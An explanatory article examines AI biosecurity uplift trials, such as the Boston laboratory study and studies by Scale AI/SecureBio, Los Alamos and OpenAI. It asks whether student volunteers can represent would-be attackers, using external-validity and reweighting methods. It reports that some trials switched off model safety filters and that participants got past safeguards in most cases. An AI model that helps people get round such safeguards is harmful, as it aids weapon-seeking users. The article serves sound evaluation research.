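# Can volunteers and students stand in for malicious actors in studies of AI misuse?

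## What do uplift studies measure, and who has taken part in them?

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Uplift is the improvement due to the AI system. AI companies, government laboratories and independent research groups run these experiments mostly because they worry that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone who would have failed alone to make a biological or chemical weapon.

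Researchers cannot test that worry directly, because they cannot ask people to build a weapon and would-be attackers do not sign up for experiments. Instead, they give students, employees and other willing people a harmless task that draws on some of the same skills, and use the results to infer what an attacker might manage. Ordinary experimental methods can measure how the participants perform, but any conclusion about attackers is an inference about people nobody has tested, and it depends heavily on who the participants were.

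### How the experiment works

Most uplift studies are designed like drug trials. Researchers recruit and screen participants, then randomly assign them to groups. The AI group may use one or more language models as well as the internet, while the internet-only group may use search engines, papers, textbooks and videos, but no AI. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and graders score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) explains that AI is compared with the internet, rather than with nothing, because a good deal of dangerous information is already online, so a model adds risk only to the extent that it improves on what people can find without it.

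The share of people who succeed without the AI system is the baseline success rate. Dividing the AI group's success rate by the baseline gives the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the AI system ÷ success rate without it

If 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed with AI, the risk ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the AI group did worse.

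People differ in ability, patience and experience. Random assignment tends to spread these differences evenly across the two groups, so that a gap in their results reflects the AI system rather than the people in each group. But randomly dividing 100 students into two groups of 50 only tends to make the groups similar to each other. It does not make the students more representative of malicious actors.

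A study's target population is the people its results are meant to describe, which in uplift studies means those who might attempt an attack. A convenience sample is a group of participants chosen because they are easy to reach, such as students who answer a campus poster or staff who volunteer, rather than because they represent a defined population. Much research on people relies on convenience samples, and this often does little harm because the target population is broad, such as adults in general. Uplift studies have an unusually narrow target population, whose members are unlikely to volunteer through these channels.

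Researchers need to choose the task as carefully as they assign participants to groups. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons and research laboratory, and drew up conditions for a good task. Above all, it must be safe even when a beginner makes mistakes. It should be hard enough that very few people finish it with the internet alone, since a comparison group that mostly succeeds leaves the AI group little room to do better. It should also match a procedure that would matter under some threat model, meaning an explicit description of an attacker's skills, aims, resources and constraints. These conditions are hard to meet together. A task that is safe for beginners is usually somewhat different from the dangerous one, and a task too hard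 for the comparison group may be too hard for nearly everybody, which is roughly what happened in the largest laboratory trial so far.

### The attacker in company policy

AI companies use uplift studies to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections, and their policies are the best source on which people the results are meant to represent. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

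A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold when it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain, and then deploy, existing kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons and a much better equipped team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programmes. A model reaches it when it can replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

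The company describes these people by their education and, for the higher threshold, their money. It doesn't specify how long they would keep trying, what risks they would accept, whether they would work in secret or how they would respond to failure. A science undergraduate comes close to the lower threshold on education alone, which may be part of why the people who commission these studies find student samples acceptable. But the threshold covers groups as well as individuals, and it covers the whole path from obtaining a weapon to using it, whereas participants in the trials below worked alone on parts of that path or on substitutes for those parts.

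OpenAI described its target more broadly in 2024. It wanted to know whether a model could meaningfully increase malicious actors' access to dangerous information, compared with the internet. It recruited both biology experts and students to see the effect on "actors with differing levels of expertise". Much like Anthropic's wording, this treats expertise as the trait that matters most.

Uplift trials can inform a company's safety decisions, but they do not determine them automatically. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong overall argument. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials with novices, meaning participants with little or no hands-on experience of the task, contributed to the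 stricter safety designation that it gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

### Trials at the laboratory bench

The largest trial in a working laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. The researchers advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with enough English to follow written protocols and no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. They also had to be free for all 39 four-hour sessions, which ran in the morning or afternoon, five days a week, over eight weeks. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol.

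Those terms probably strongly influenced who took part, since a daytime commitment through July and August suits a student on summer break much better than someone with a full-time job. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, 32% from other STEM fields, and 18% from the humanities or other disciplines. On a 30-point survey of experience in biology, 84% scored 10 or lower.

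Participants in the Boston sample had studied about the right subjects for the lower Anthropic threshold, but their practical skill was near the bottom of the range it covers. A biology graduate who had spent a summer working with cells would have a "basic technical background" by any reading of the policy, yet Active Site would have turned that person away for having too much experience. The rule makes sense for a study of novices, but it means that the result describes only some of the people the threshold covers, and probably not the most capable of them.

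The participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping a line of cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a laboratory virus not known to cause disease, and measuring genetic material. Together, the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals and safety training but no protocols. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks. They could not study the subject at home, send messages or ask anyone for help. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally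 block dangerous requests switched off.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, of 0.24 to 2.62. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and practised forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result does not rule out that AI helped these students.

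Other measures suggested that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

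Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They chose this analysis after the fact. The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

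The researchers obtained the 1.42 estimate of AI's effect by predicting results for hypothetical new tasks and new participants, who were assumed to vary in the same way as the people who answered the Boston advertisements. The width of the interval therefore reflects chance, differences between tasks and differences among such volunteers, but not any difference between those volunteers and attackers.

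Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI access depended on the person. A trait that changes the size of that effect, such as prior training, is called an effect modifier. If the trial had found a strong one, anyone applying the result elsewhere would need to know how common that trait is among attackers. The researchers examined nonverbal reasoning, prior experience of biology, prior experience with language models and the use of YouTube searches, and found no effect modifier. This evidence is weak, because such tests need far more data than a test of the overall effect, and too few people completed the harder tasks to run them on anything but cell culture. Five out of six participants also scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the trial could reveal little about the effect of experience.

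Planning errors also help explain the low success rates. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and RAND, the American policy research institute. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that takes place entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used wrong ones at the bench. By the new count, only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41% at the hands-on step, compared with about 21% implied by the earlier count.

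Wrong advice from the models accounted for part of the trouble. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. They acknowledge that the people who used the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. But an uplift study's results depend on both the participants and the models they use. If newer models give good answers even to clumsy questions, a participant's skill at asking may matter less than it did in 2025, and a limit that seemed to come from participants' inexperience may disappear with the next release.

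In a far smaller trial at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten of the laboratory's employees who had never worked at a biology bench and randomly divided them into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, and the other also had OpenAI's o1 model. The task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Each person had two attempts. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet-only group.

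Each group had only five people, so the difference between them amounts to one person. The observers had also agreed to help anyone who got stuck. This kept participants going so that the team could watch the later stages, but it made any measure of what people could do unaided less reliable. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and do not present the numbers as a test. They argue that work of this kind should record how people use AI and where they go wrong, rather than aim for statistical significance.

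They also write that drawing participants from a truly representative population is "probably impossible". They expect most studies of this type to use college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and to have a working knowledge of AI already. They propose giving up on representing attackers and describing the participants as fully as the ethics rules allow, so that researchers can learn how different sorts of people use these systems. This is a reasonable aim for a scientist who wants to know how uplift comes about. It is less useful to a company deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, because the company needs to know how much uplift there is, and for whom.

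Paying participants raises a similar difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that payment could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but note that it could also attract people who come for the money and therefore approach the work differently. Active Site paid participants for attendance, and they attended an average of 37 out of 39 sessions.

### Trials at a desk

Most participants in uplift studies have answered questions or written plans, without doing any laboratory work. OpenAI's study of January 2024 was the largest of its time, and later trials follow its basic design. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, it randomly chose who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant had up to five hours, under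 supervision, to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. The company interpreted the results as a possible mild uplift, mainly for experts, and as a starting point for better studies. The numbers are long out of date as a measure of current AI.

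Every participant had to be an American citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. These precautions are sensible for an exercise that walks people through the stages of an attack, but they also exclude anyone with a criminal record, which makes the sample less representative of malicious actors.

OpenAI also declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general from its sample, which was more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25. It rightly declined to compare the students with the experts, who had used a special research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version and lost some time to its refusals. The experts' larger gain may therefore come from their training, the more compliant model, or both.

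*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If this plausible explanation is right, studies of novices will understate the uplift for people with a biology degree. The trials described here cannot settle whether it is, because OpenAI's groups differed in both expertise and the model they used, and Active Site admitted hardly anyone with experience.

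In a desk-based study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing services to AI developers, Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of self-described novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people came from backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, and answered many written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most of the people on these tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on long coding problems, typically one each, and the researchers thank "the engineering volunteers" in their acknowledgements.

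Only the 47 programmers were randomly assigned to the AI group or the internet-only group. The other ten alternated, answering one task with AI and the next without it. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, which cancels out differences in ability. Because there were only ten of them, their many answers can show fairly precisely how much AI helped those ten, but much less about how the effect varies from person to person.

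Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On one of these, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical virology, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. The AI group did not do better on the eighth, a long design problem for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper in advance. They suspect that this removed the search for the right source, where AI might have helped most.

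Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18% and is consistent with the reported rise to "over 17%". If accuracy itself had been 4.16 times higher, it would have reached about 21%. The ratio of the two accuracies (the risk ratio) is nearer three and a half, which is still a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy, without saying that it is an odds ratio.

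The same review compares this result with the Boston trial and concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital work than for work at the bench. That may well be true, but the participants also differed. The bench work involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had to keep cells alive, while the digital work involved ten people from non-STEM backgrounds and 47 programmers, who had to answer questions. No published trial of this size has given both kinds of task to the same people, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap.

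Some of the Scale AI participants were novices in biology but experienced with AI. They included what Zhang and colleagues call "expert red teamers", people engaged to act as the adversary in a test, and some had experience in evaluating language models or writing instructions for them. In one of the study's most noticed findings, participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards in 89.6% of cases. It is hard to tell from this sample how far that would hold for people who had never tested a model.

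Yet even these participants did not get as much from the models as they could have. On several sets of problems, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while people with AI averaged 0.253. Incentives may have played some part, because most participants on the written tasks received no reward for a good score and so had little reason to work hard for the right answer. The researchers cite the lack of reward as a reason to trust that nobody in the comparison condition secretly used AI.

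Zhang and colleagues chose varied participants "to represent different threat vectors", and they infer that a growing number of people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. The trial gives good evidence that 2025 models could help someone without training reach expert answers, but it could not test whether its 57 participants represent any group that attackers come from.

### Smaller trials, later trials and the four samples

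Many other uplift trials have been even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) has a table of earlier work that includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants, and RAND's red-team study, which used 15 small teams. Neither Anthropic trial found significant uplift. With groups this small, a few unusual participants can change the result, whatever population they came from.

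A trial from late 2026 also changes the comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model's safety tests included a small planning trial with novices in which the comparison group used another AI model instead of the internet alone. This trial measures what the new model adds to the AI that people already have. That difference could be close to zero even if both models help novices a great deal, so the result isn't comparable with those of the internet-only trials. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests measuring against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

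Judging by their published descriptions, all four main studies used convenience samples rather than drawing participants at random from a defined population. The studies differed a good deal in whom they recruited.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment and pay | Task and comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 novices; 81% undergraduates; 82% from STEM fields | Advertisements around Boston; hourly pay and a bonus | Eight weeks of laboratory work; random assignment | Core sequence completed by 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without; pooled risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
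| Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI and SecureBio) | 57 biology novices: 10 with non-STEM backgrounds, 47 with STEM backgrounds and programming experience | Mostly hourly staff on the written tasks; "engineering volunteers" thanked in the paper | Questions and coding problems; random assignment for the 47 only | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | 10 employees with no experience of laboratory biology | Volunteers from the laboratory's own staff | Three-day laboratory task, two attempts, expert help when stuck; random assignment | Finished by 4 of 5 with AI and 3 of 5 without; confirmed by the final test for 3 and 2 |
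| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biologists with PhDs; 50 people at student level, median age 25 | US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check | Five written tasks in up to five hours; random assignment within each set of 50 | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not statistically significant |

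## What must hold for a result to carry over from participants to attackers?

An uplift study has external validity if its result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the study. A 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell gives the usual definition, which is "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". The research network EGAP quotes this definition in its guide *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* and gives the classic example of economics or psychology experiments on college students, whose results may not hold for the broader public.

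An experiment's external validity depends on whom and what its results are meant to apply to. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, ask researchers to name the population, treatment, outcome and context they have in mind. For an uplift study, the population might be people with a science degree who want to cause mass casualties. The treatment is the AI access such people would have, possibly with safety filters that the study switched off. The outcome is a usable weapon rather than a harmless substitute, and the context includes working in secret. How closely a study matches a real attack can differ across these four elements.

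Few researchers state what must hold for their results to generalise. Egami and Hartman found that 11% of the experimental studies in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed external validity in the main text, and that none discussed the conditions under which generalising would be credible. Under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for uplift studies, researchers should define their target population, distinguish it from their sample and state when readers should not extrapolate.

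In misuse research, better reporting would solve only part of the problem. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience running uplift studies. They report that the students and professionals who stand in for malicious actors differ systematically from them in motives, incentives and constraints.

In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) call applying a study's results to a target population a problem of generalizability if the study population lies inside the target population, as when doctors want to apply a drug trial's results to all patients with the same disease. They call it a problem of transportability if at least part of the study population lies outside the target population. Uplift studies face this second problem because hardly any student volunteers can be would-be attackers,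 and this limits how much statistical adjustment can help.

### When an unrepresentative sample matters

Experience with chatbots may be an effect modifier, changing how much AI helps. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert who expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. If so, a sample of practised users would overstate how much AI helps beginners.

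A trait can affect success without changing the effect of AI. People with steady hands might do better in the lab by the same margin whether or not they have a chatbot. A sample with too many of them would overstate how often people succeed, but not how many percentage points AI adds to the success rate.

According to Degtiar and Rose, differences between people bias the estimated effect only if some people are more likely than others to take part, the effect varies from person to person, and a person's likelihood of taking part is correlated with the size of the effect on them. Undergraduates made up a far larger share of participants in Active Site's Boston laboratory trial than they would of any plausible population of attackers. That distorts the trial's estimate of uplift only if being an undergraduate, or something correlated with it, changes how much AI helps.

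The best argument for using convenience samples is that an effect may vary little between people. Egami and Hartman cite research showing that, for this reason, convenience samples gave similar estimates to nationally representative ones in some survey experiments, even though the participants were quite different. But survey experiments mostly ask people to read something and respond. Prior skill is much more likely to affect how much AI helps over eight weeks of laboratory work.

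### Reweighting the result

If researchers know which traits modify the effect, they may be able to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only thing that matters, the solution is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages. For uplift studies, the formula is:

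effect in the target population = sum, over all types of person, of (effect for that type × that type's share of the target population)

The formula depends on two conditions. The first, exchangeability, is that people of the same measured type respond alike in both populations. If the types are "STEM-trained" and "other", AI must help a STEM-trained attacker as much, on average, as it helps a STEM-trained volunteer. The second, coverage (which statisticians often call positivity), is that every type of person in the target population also appears in the sample. Otherwise the formula requires an effect that nobody has measured.

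*Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs*, a paper on medical trials, describes both as strong assumptions. Degtiar and Rose add that the treatment must be the same inside and outside the study, and that taking part must not itself change the effect. In the Boston study, "access to AI" included four hours of training and models with their filters switched off, and an attacker might have neither.

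### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of STEM-trained people succeed at some task without AI and 15% succeed with it, while among everyone else 2% succeed without AI and 6% with it. Suppose also that 80% of a study's participants are STEM-trained, but only 30% of the people who might attempt an attack are.

In the sample, the success rate without AI is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, and with AI it is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 6% = 13.2%. Under the target population's shares, the rates are 4.4% without AI and 8.7% with AI.

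| Group | STEM-trained | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-trained people only | 100% | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.50 |
| Other people only | 0% | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.00 |
| Study sample | 80% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 4.8 points | 1.57 |
| Target population | 30% | 4.4% | 8.7% | 4.3 points | 1.98 |

How much the sample matters depends on the measure. The gain from AI is 4.8 percentage points in the sample and 4.3 in the target, a small difference for most purposes. But the sample understates the relative effect, with a risk ratio of 1.57 compared with 1.98 in the target. A study would therefore report a 57% increase in success when AI nearly doubles it in the target population. The success rate with AI is also about a third lower in the target, so the sample overstates how often attackers would succeed.

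The ratio differs so much because the two types start from very different baselines. Adding 4 points to 2% triples it, while adding 5 points to 10% raises it by only half. When baselines differ, an effect that is the same for everyone in percentage points must differ as a ratio, and vice versa, unless AI has no effect. A claim that some trait "does not modify the effect" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, likewise note that exchangeability depends on the scale on which researchers define the effect.

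The formula works for success rates and for differences between them, but not for risk ratios. Averaging the two risk ratios by the target's shares gives 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.55, which is wrong. The correct ratio comes from reweighting each group's success rate and then dividing.

The gain is usually closer to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. If 1,000 people from the invented target population each made one attempt, AI would add about 43 successes. The ratio is useful to someone who has a separate estimate of attackers' baseline success rate, but it can mislead if that estimate is based on people who differ from the trial's participants. With a baseline of 1%, multiplying by 1.57 predicts a rate of 1.57%, while adding 4.8 points predicts 5.8%, and the trial cannot show which prediction is better.

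The 30% figure was an assumption, and nobody has a survey of would-be attackers that could replace it. When a share is unknown, Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for it and reporting the effect across the whole range. They illustrate this with synthetic data modelled on a real HIV trial. The trial recorded which patients had severely suppressed immune systems, but the data on the wider patient population did not. Varying the share of these patients in the wider population from 20% to 60% changed the estimated benefit only from about 36 to 39 immune cells per millilitre of blood, so not knowing the share made very little difference to the estimate.

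In the invented example, the method puts the gain between 4 and 5 points whatever the share of STEM-trained attackers, but the risk ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. Not knowing who the attackers are is therefore a serious problem for estimating the risk ratio, though it hardly affects the estimate of the gain.

### People with the same label

Exchangeability can fail even when the types seem well chosen. In another example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the researchers in Los Angeles record language skill instead of age. Language skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker with a given level of skill will tend to be younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level, and will respond differently to the treatment. Reweighting by language skill would then make the estimate worse. If the two cities had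 the same mix of ages, the estimate would need no correction.

"STEM-trained" may be a label of this kind. In Boston, it mostly meant an undergraduate with hardly any laboratory experience. Among people who might attempt an attack, it could mean a 45-year-old laboratory technician or someone who left university years ago. If practical experience determines how much AI helps, reweighting by degree subject would wrongly treat these people as interchangeable.

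Researchers need to know why two populations differ, as well as by how much. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two causal accounts that call for different corrections, and more data of the same kind would not show which account is right. They propose drawing a causal diagram and marking each part that might work differently in the two populations. If every part needs a mark, nothing learned in one population can carry over to the other.

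They also complain that researchers discussing external validity prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". An uplift study declares a threat when it lists "our participants were not attackers" among its limitations. A licence, to use their term, to carry the result over to attackers would need a more definite assumption. One example is that, given equal laboratory experience, AI raises the chance of success by the same number of percentage points for biology graduates who mean harm as for those who don't. This may be false, but other people can dispute it and look for evidence.

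### Traits that no participant has

Reweighting counts some participants more heavily than others. In the invented example, each STEM-trained participant gets a weight of 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, and everyone else gets 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5. In a trial the size of Boston's, about 31 people would have to represent 70% of the target population, which would make the estimate noisy.

A weight for intent to kill cannot be calculated. Everyone in the target population has that intent and presumably nobody in the sample does, so the weight would be 100 divided by zero. No statistical method can create participants of a type that the study did not include, and recruiting another thousand harmless students would not change that.

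According to Egami and Hartman, researchers can reweight a result to account for a trait only if that trait varies within the experiment. Their example is a campaign to raise voter turnout. If researchers test it across Florida, in both safe and competitive districts, they can reweight the results for a state with a different mix. If they test it in one safe district, they have no data on how it works in a competitive one. In the Boston sample, researchers can reweight for STEM training, which varied, but not for intent, which did not.

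Degtiar and Rose make a related point about transporting results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Researchers cannot adjust for hospital type, because it is what separates the two populations, so they have to assume that it makes no difference once they have adjusted for everything else. Researchers who apply the result of an uplift study to attackers make the same assumption about malicious intent. Intent might have no influence on how much a chatbot helps with a protocol, but a trial without malicious participants provides no evidence either way.

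One option is to narrow the claim to the kinds of people studied. Nguyen and colleagues used an HIV trial whose patients were aged 16 to 75, while the target population was aged 13 to 80. They suggest asking clinical experts about the missing ages or, where the data allow it, limiting the conclusion to people aged 16 to 75. An uplift study could similarly limit its conclusion to people with little laboratory experience, but limiting it to people without malicious intent would exclude every attacker.

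The remaining option is to bound the difference that the missing trait could make. This sensitivity analysis is more speculative than the one for an unknown share of STEM graduates. Nguyen and colleagues considered extending their method to effect modifiers that the trial had not recorded, and concluded that this was impossible. The bounds therefore have to come from outside the trial.

Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, show how such limits work by using experiments on small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their model has nine terms for differences such as interest rates and loan sizes, but six countries allow only five independent comparisons, so many different predictions fit the data equally well. More borrowers in each country would make the existing comparisons more precise without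 adding a new one. Boyarsky and colleagues therefore state how large each influence could reasonably be, or in which direction it could work, and compute the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data and those restrictions.

In a simplified case of theirs, two sites differ in two features, and the treatment effect is 1.2 units larger at the site with both features than at the site with neither. A third site has only one of the features. Without further assumptions, the effect there could be anything, because that feature might add 50 units while the other subtracts 48.8. If neither feature can change the effect by more than 1 unit in either direction, the feature at the third site must add between 0.2 and 1 unit.

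The same reasoning applies to a trait that all participants share, though the data are then even less useful. In the invented example, reweighting for STEM training put the gain at 4.3 points. If malicious intent could raise or lower that by at most 3 points, the gain for attackers is between 1.3 and 7.3 points. If it could change the gain by up to 5 points, the range is −0.7 to 9.3, and AI might not help attackers at all. The 4.3 comes from the trial, but the 3 or 5 is somebody's judgement, and the main reason to state it is that readers can then substitute their own.

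Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding restrictions one at a time and showing how each changes the range. They also warn that their analysis depends on the influences adding up as they do in their model. Even so, such bounds give researchers a specific question to investigate. In the invented example, malicious intent would have to remove more than 4.3 points of gain before AI stopped helping on average, and evidence about real offenders could make that seem likely or unlikely.

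Other methods for non-random samples also have demanding requirements. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* covers trials in which participation was not random, but it needs at least summary information about the traits of the target population. A patient registry or survey can supply this for many diseases, but there is no equivalent for would-be attackers.

### Why small trials rarely find effect modifiers

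The Boston trial found no effect modifiers, but its sample's make-up could still matter, because testing for effect modifiers takes far more participants than testing for an overall effect.

Suppose researchers split the participants into two equal halves by some trait. The variance of each half's estimated effect, a measure of random error, is twice that of the whole trial because each half has half as many people. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as big as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same figure. If the difference is half as big as the overall effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many.

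Unequal groups make this worse. With an 84 to 16 split, like Boston's on biology experience, the multiplier rises from 4 to about 7.4, assuming that results are equally variable in both groups.

In the invented example, a study would need about 1,300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall gain at the 5% significance level. It would need about 11,000 to detect that the risk ratio is twice as high for people without STEM training, and about 100,000 to detect the one-point difference in gain between the two types. The Boston trial had 153 participants, so it could have missed very large effect modifiers.

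Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers who are unsure whether a trait modifies the effect treat it as though it does, since trials usually lack the power to find out. That is sensible advice for uplift studies. It would also help if researchers reported how large a difference between types their data could rule out, because "we found no effect modifier" could mean that a study excluded all but trivial differences or that it excluded hardly any.

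### What successes and failures can establish

A claim about how often attackers would succeed needs the most support. Everything that affects success must be the same for participants and attackers, including the task, equipment, time and skill, even if it doesn't change how much AI helps. In the invented example, correcting for a single trait cut the success rate with AI from 13.2% to 8.7%. In Boston, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence with AI, but they were students working with harmless materials in a stocked laboratory, so that figure is no basis for estimating the success rate of terrorists.

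A relative effect can carry over despite more differences than an absolute effect can, because anything that changes success rates in the same proportion with and without AI cancels out. If working in secret halved both rates in the invented target population, from 4.4% and 8.7% to 2.2% and 4.35%, the risk ratio would still be 1.98, although the gain would fall from 4.3 percentage points to about 2.2. The ratio would change if AI were especially good or bad at handling problems that attackers have and volunteers don't. For example, someone with poor equipment has more to troubleshoot, and might get more out of a model that is good at troubleshooting.

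Sometimes researchers only need to know whether AI helps attackers, not how much. For this, Egami and Hartman propose deliberately testing varied groups, including some expected to benefit less than the target population and some expected to benefit more. If AI helps every group, and the effect for attackers lies within the range of the groups' effects, then AI helps attackers too. Researchers still have to argue that the range is wide enough to include the effect for attackers, but this is less demanding than estimating the size of that effect. Future uplift studies could realistically take this approach by recruiting separate groups with different levels of training.

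A study can show that a task is possible without a representative sample, because one success is enough, however unusual the person who succeeds. Five of the 76 people in Boston's internet-only group completed the core sequence, which shows that someone with hardly any laboratory experience can do it within eight weeks, given a stocked laboratory and the internet.

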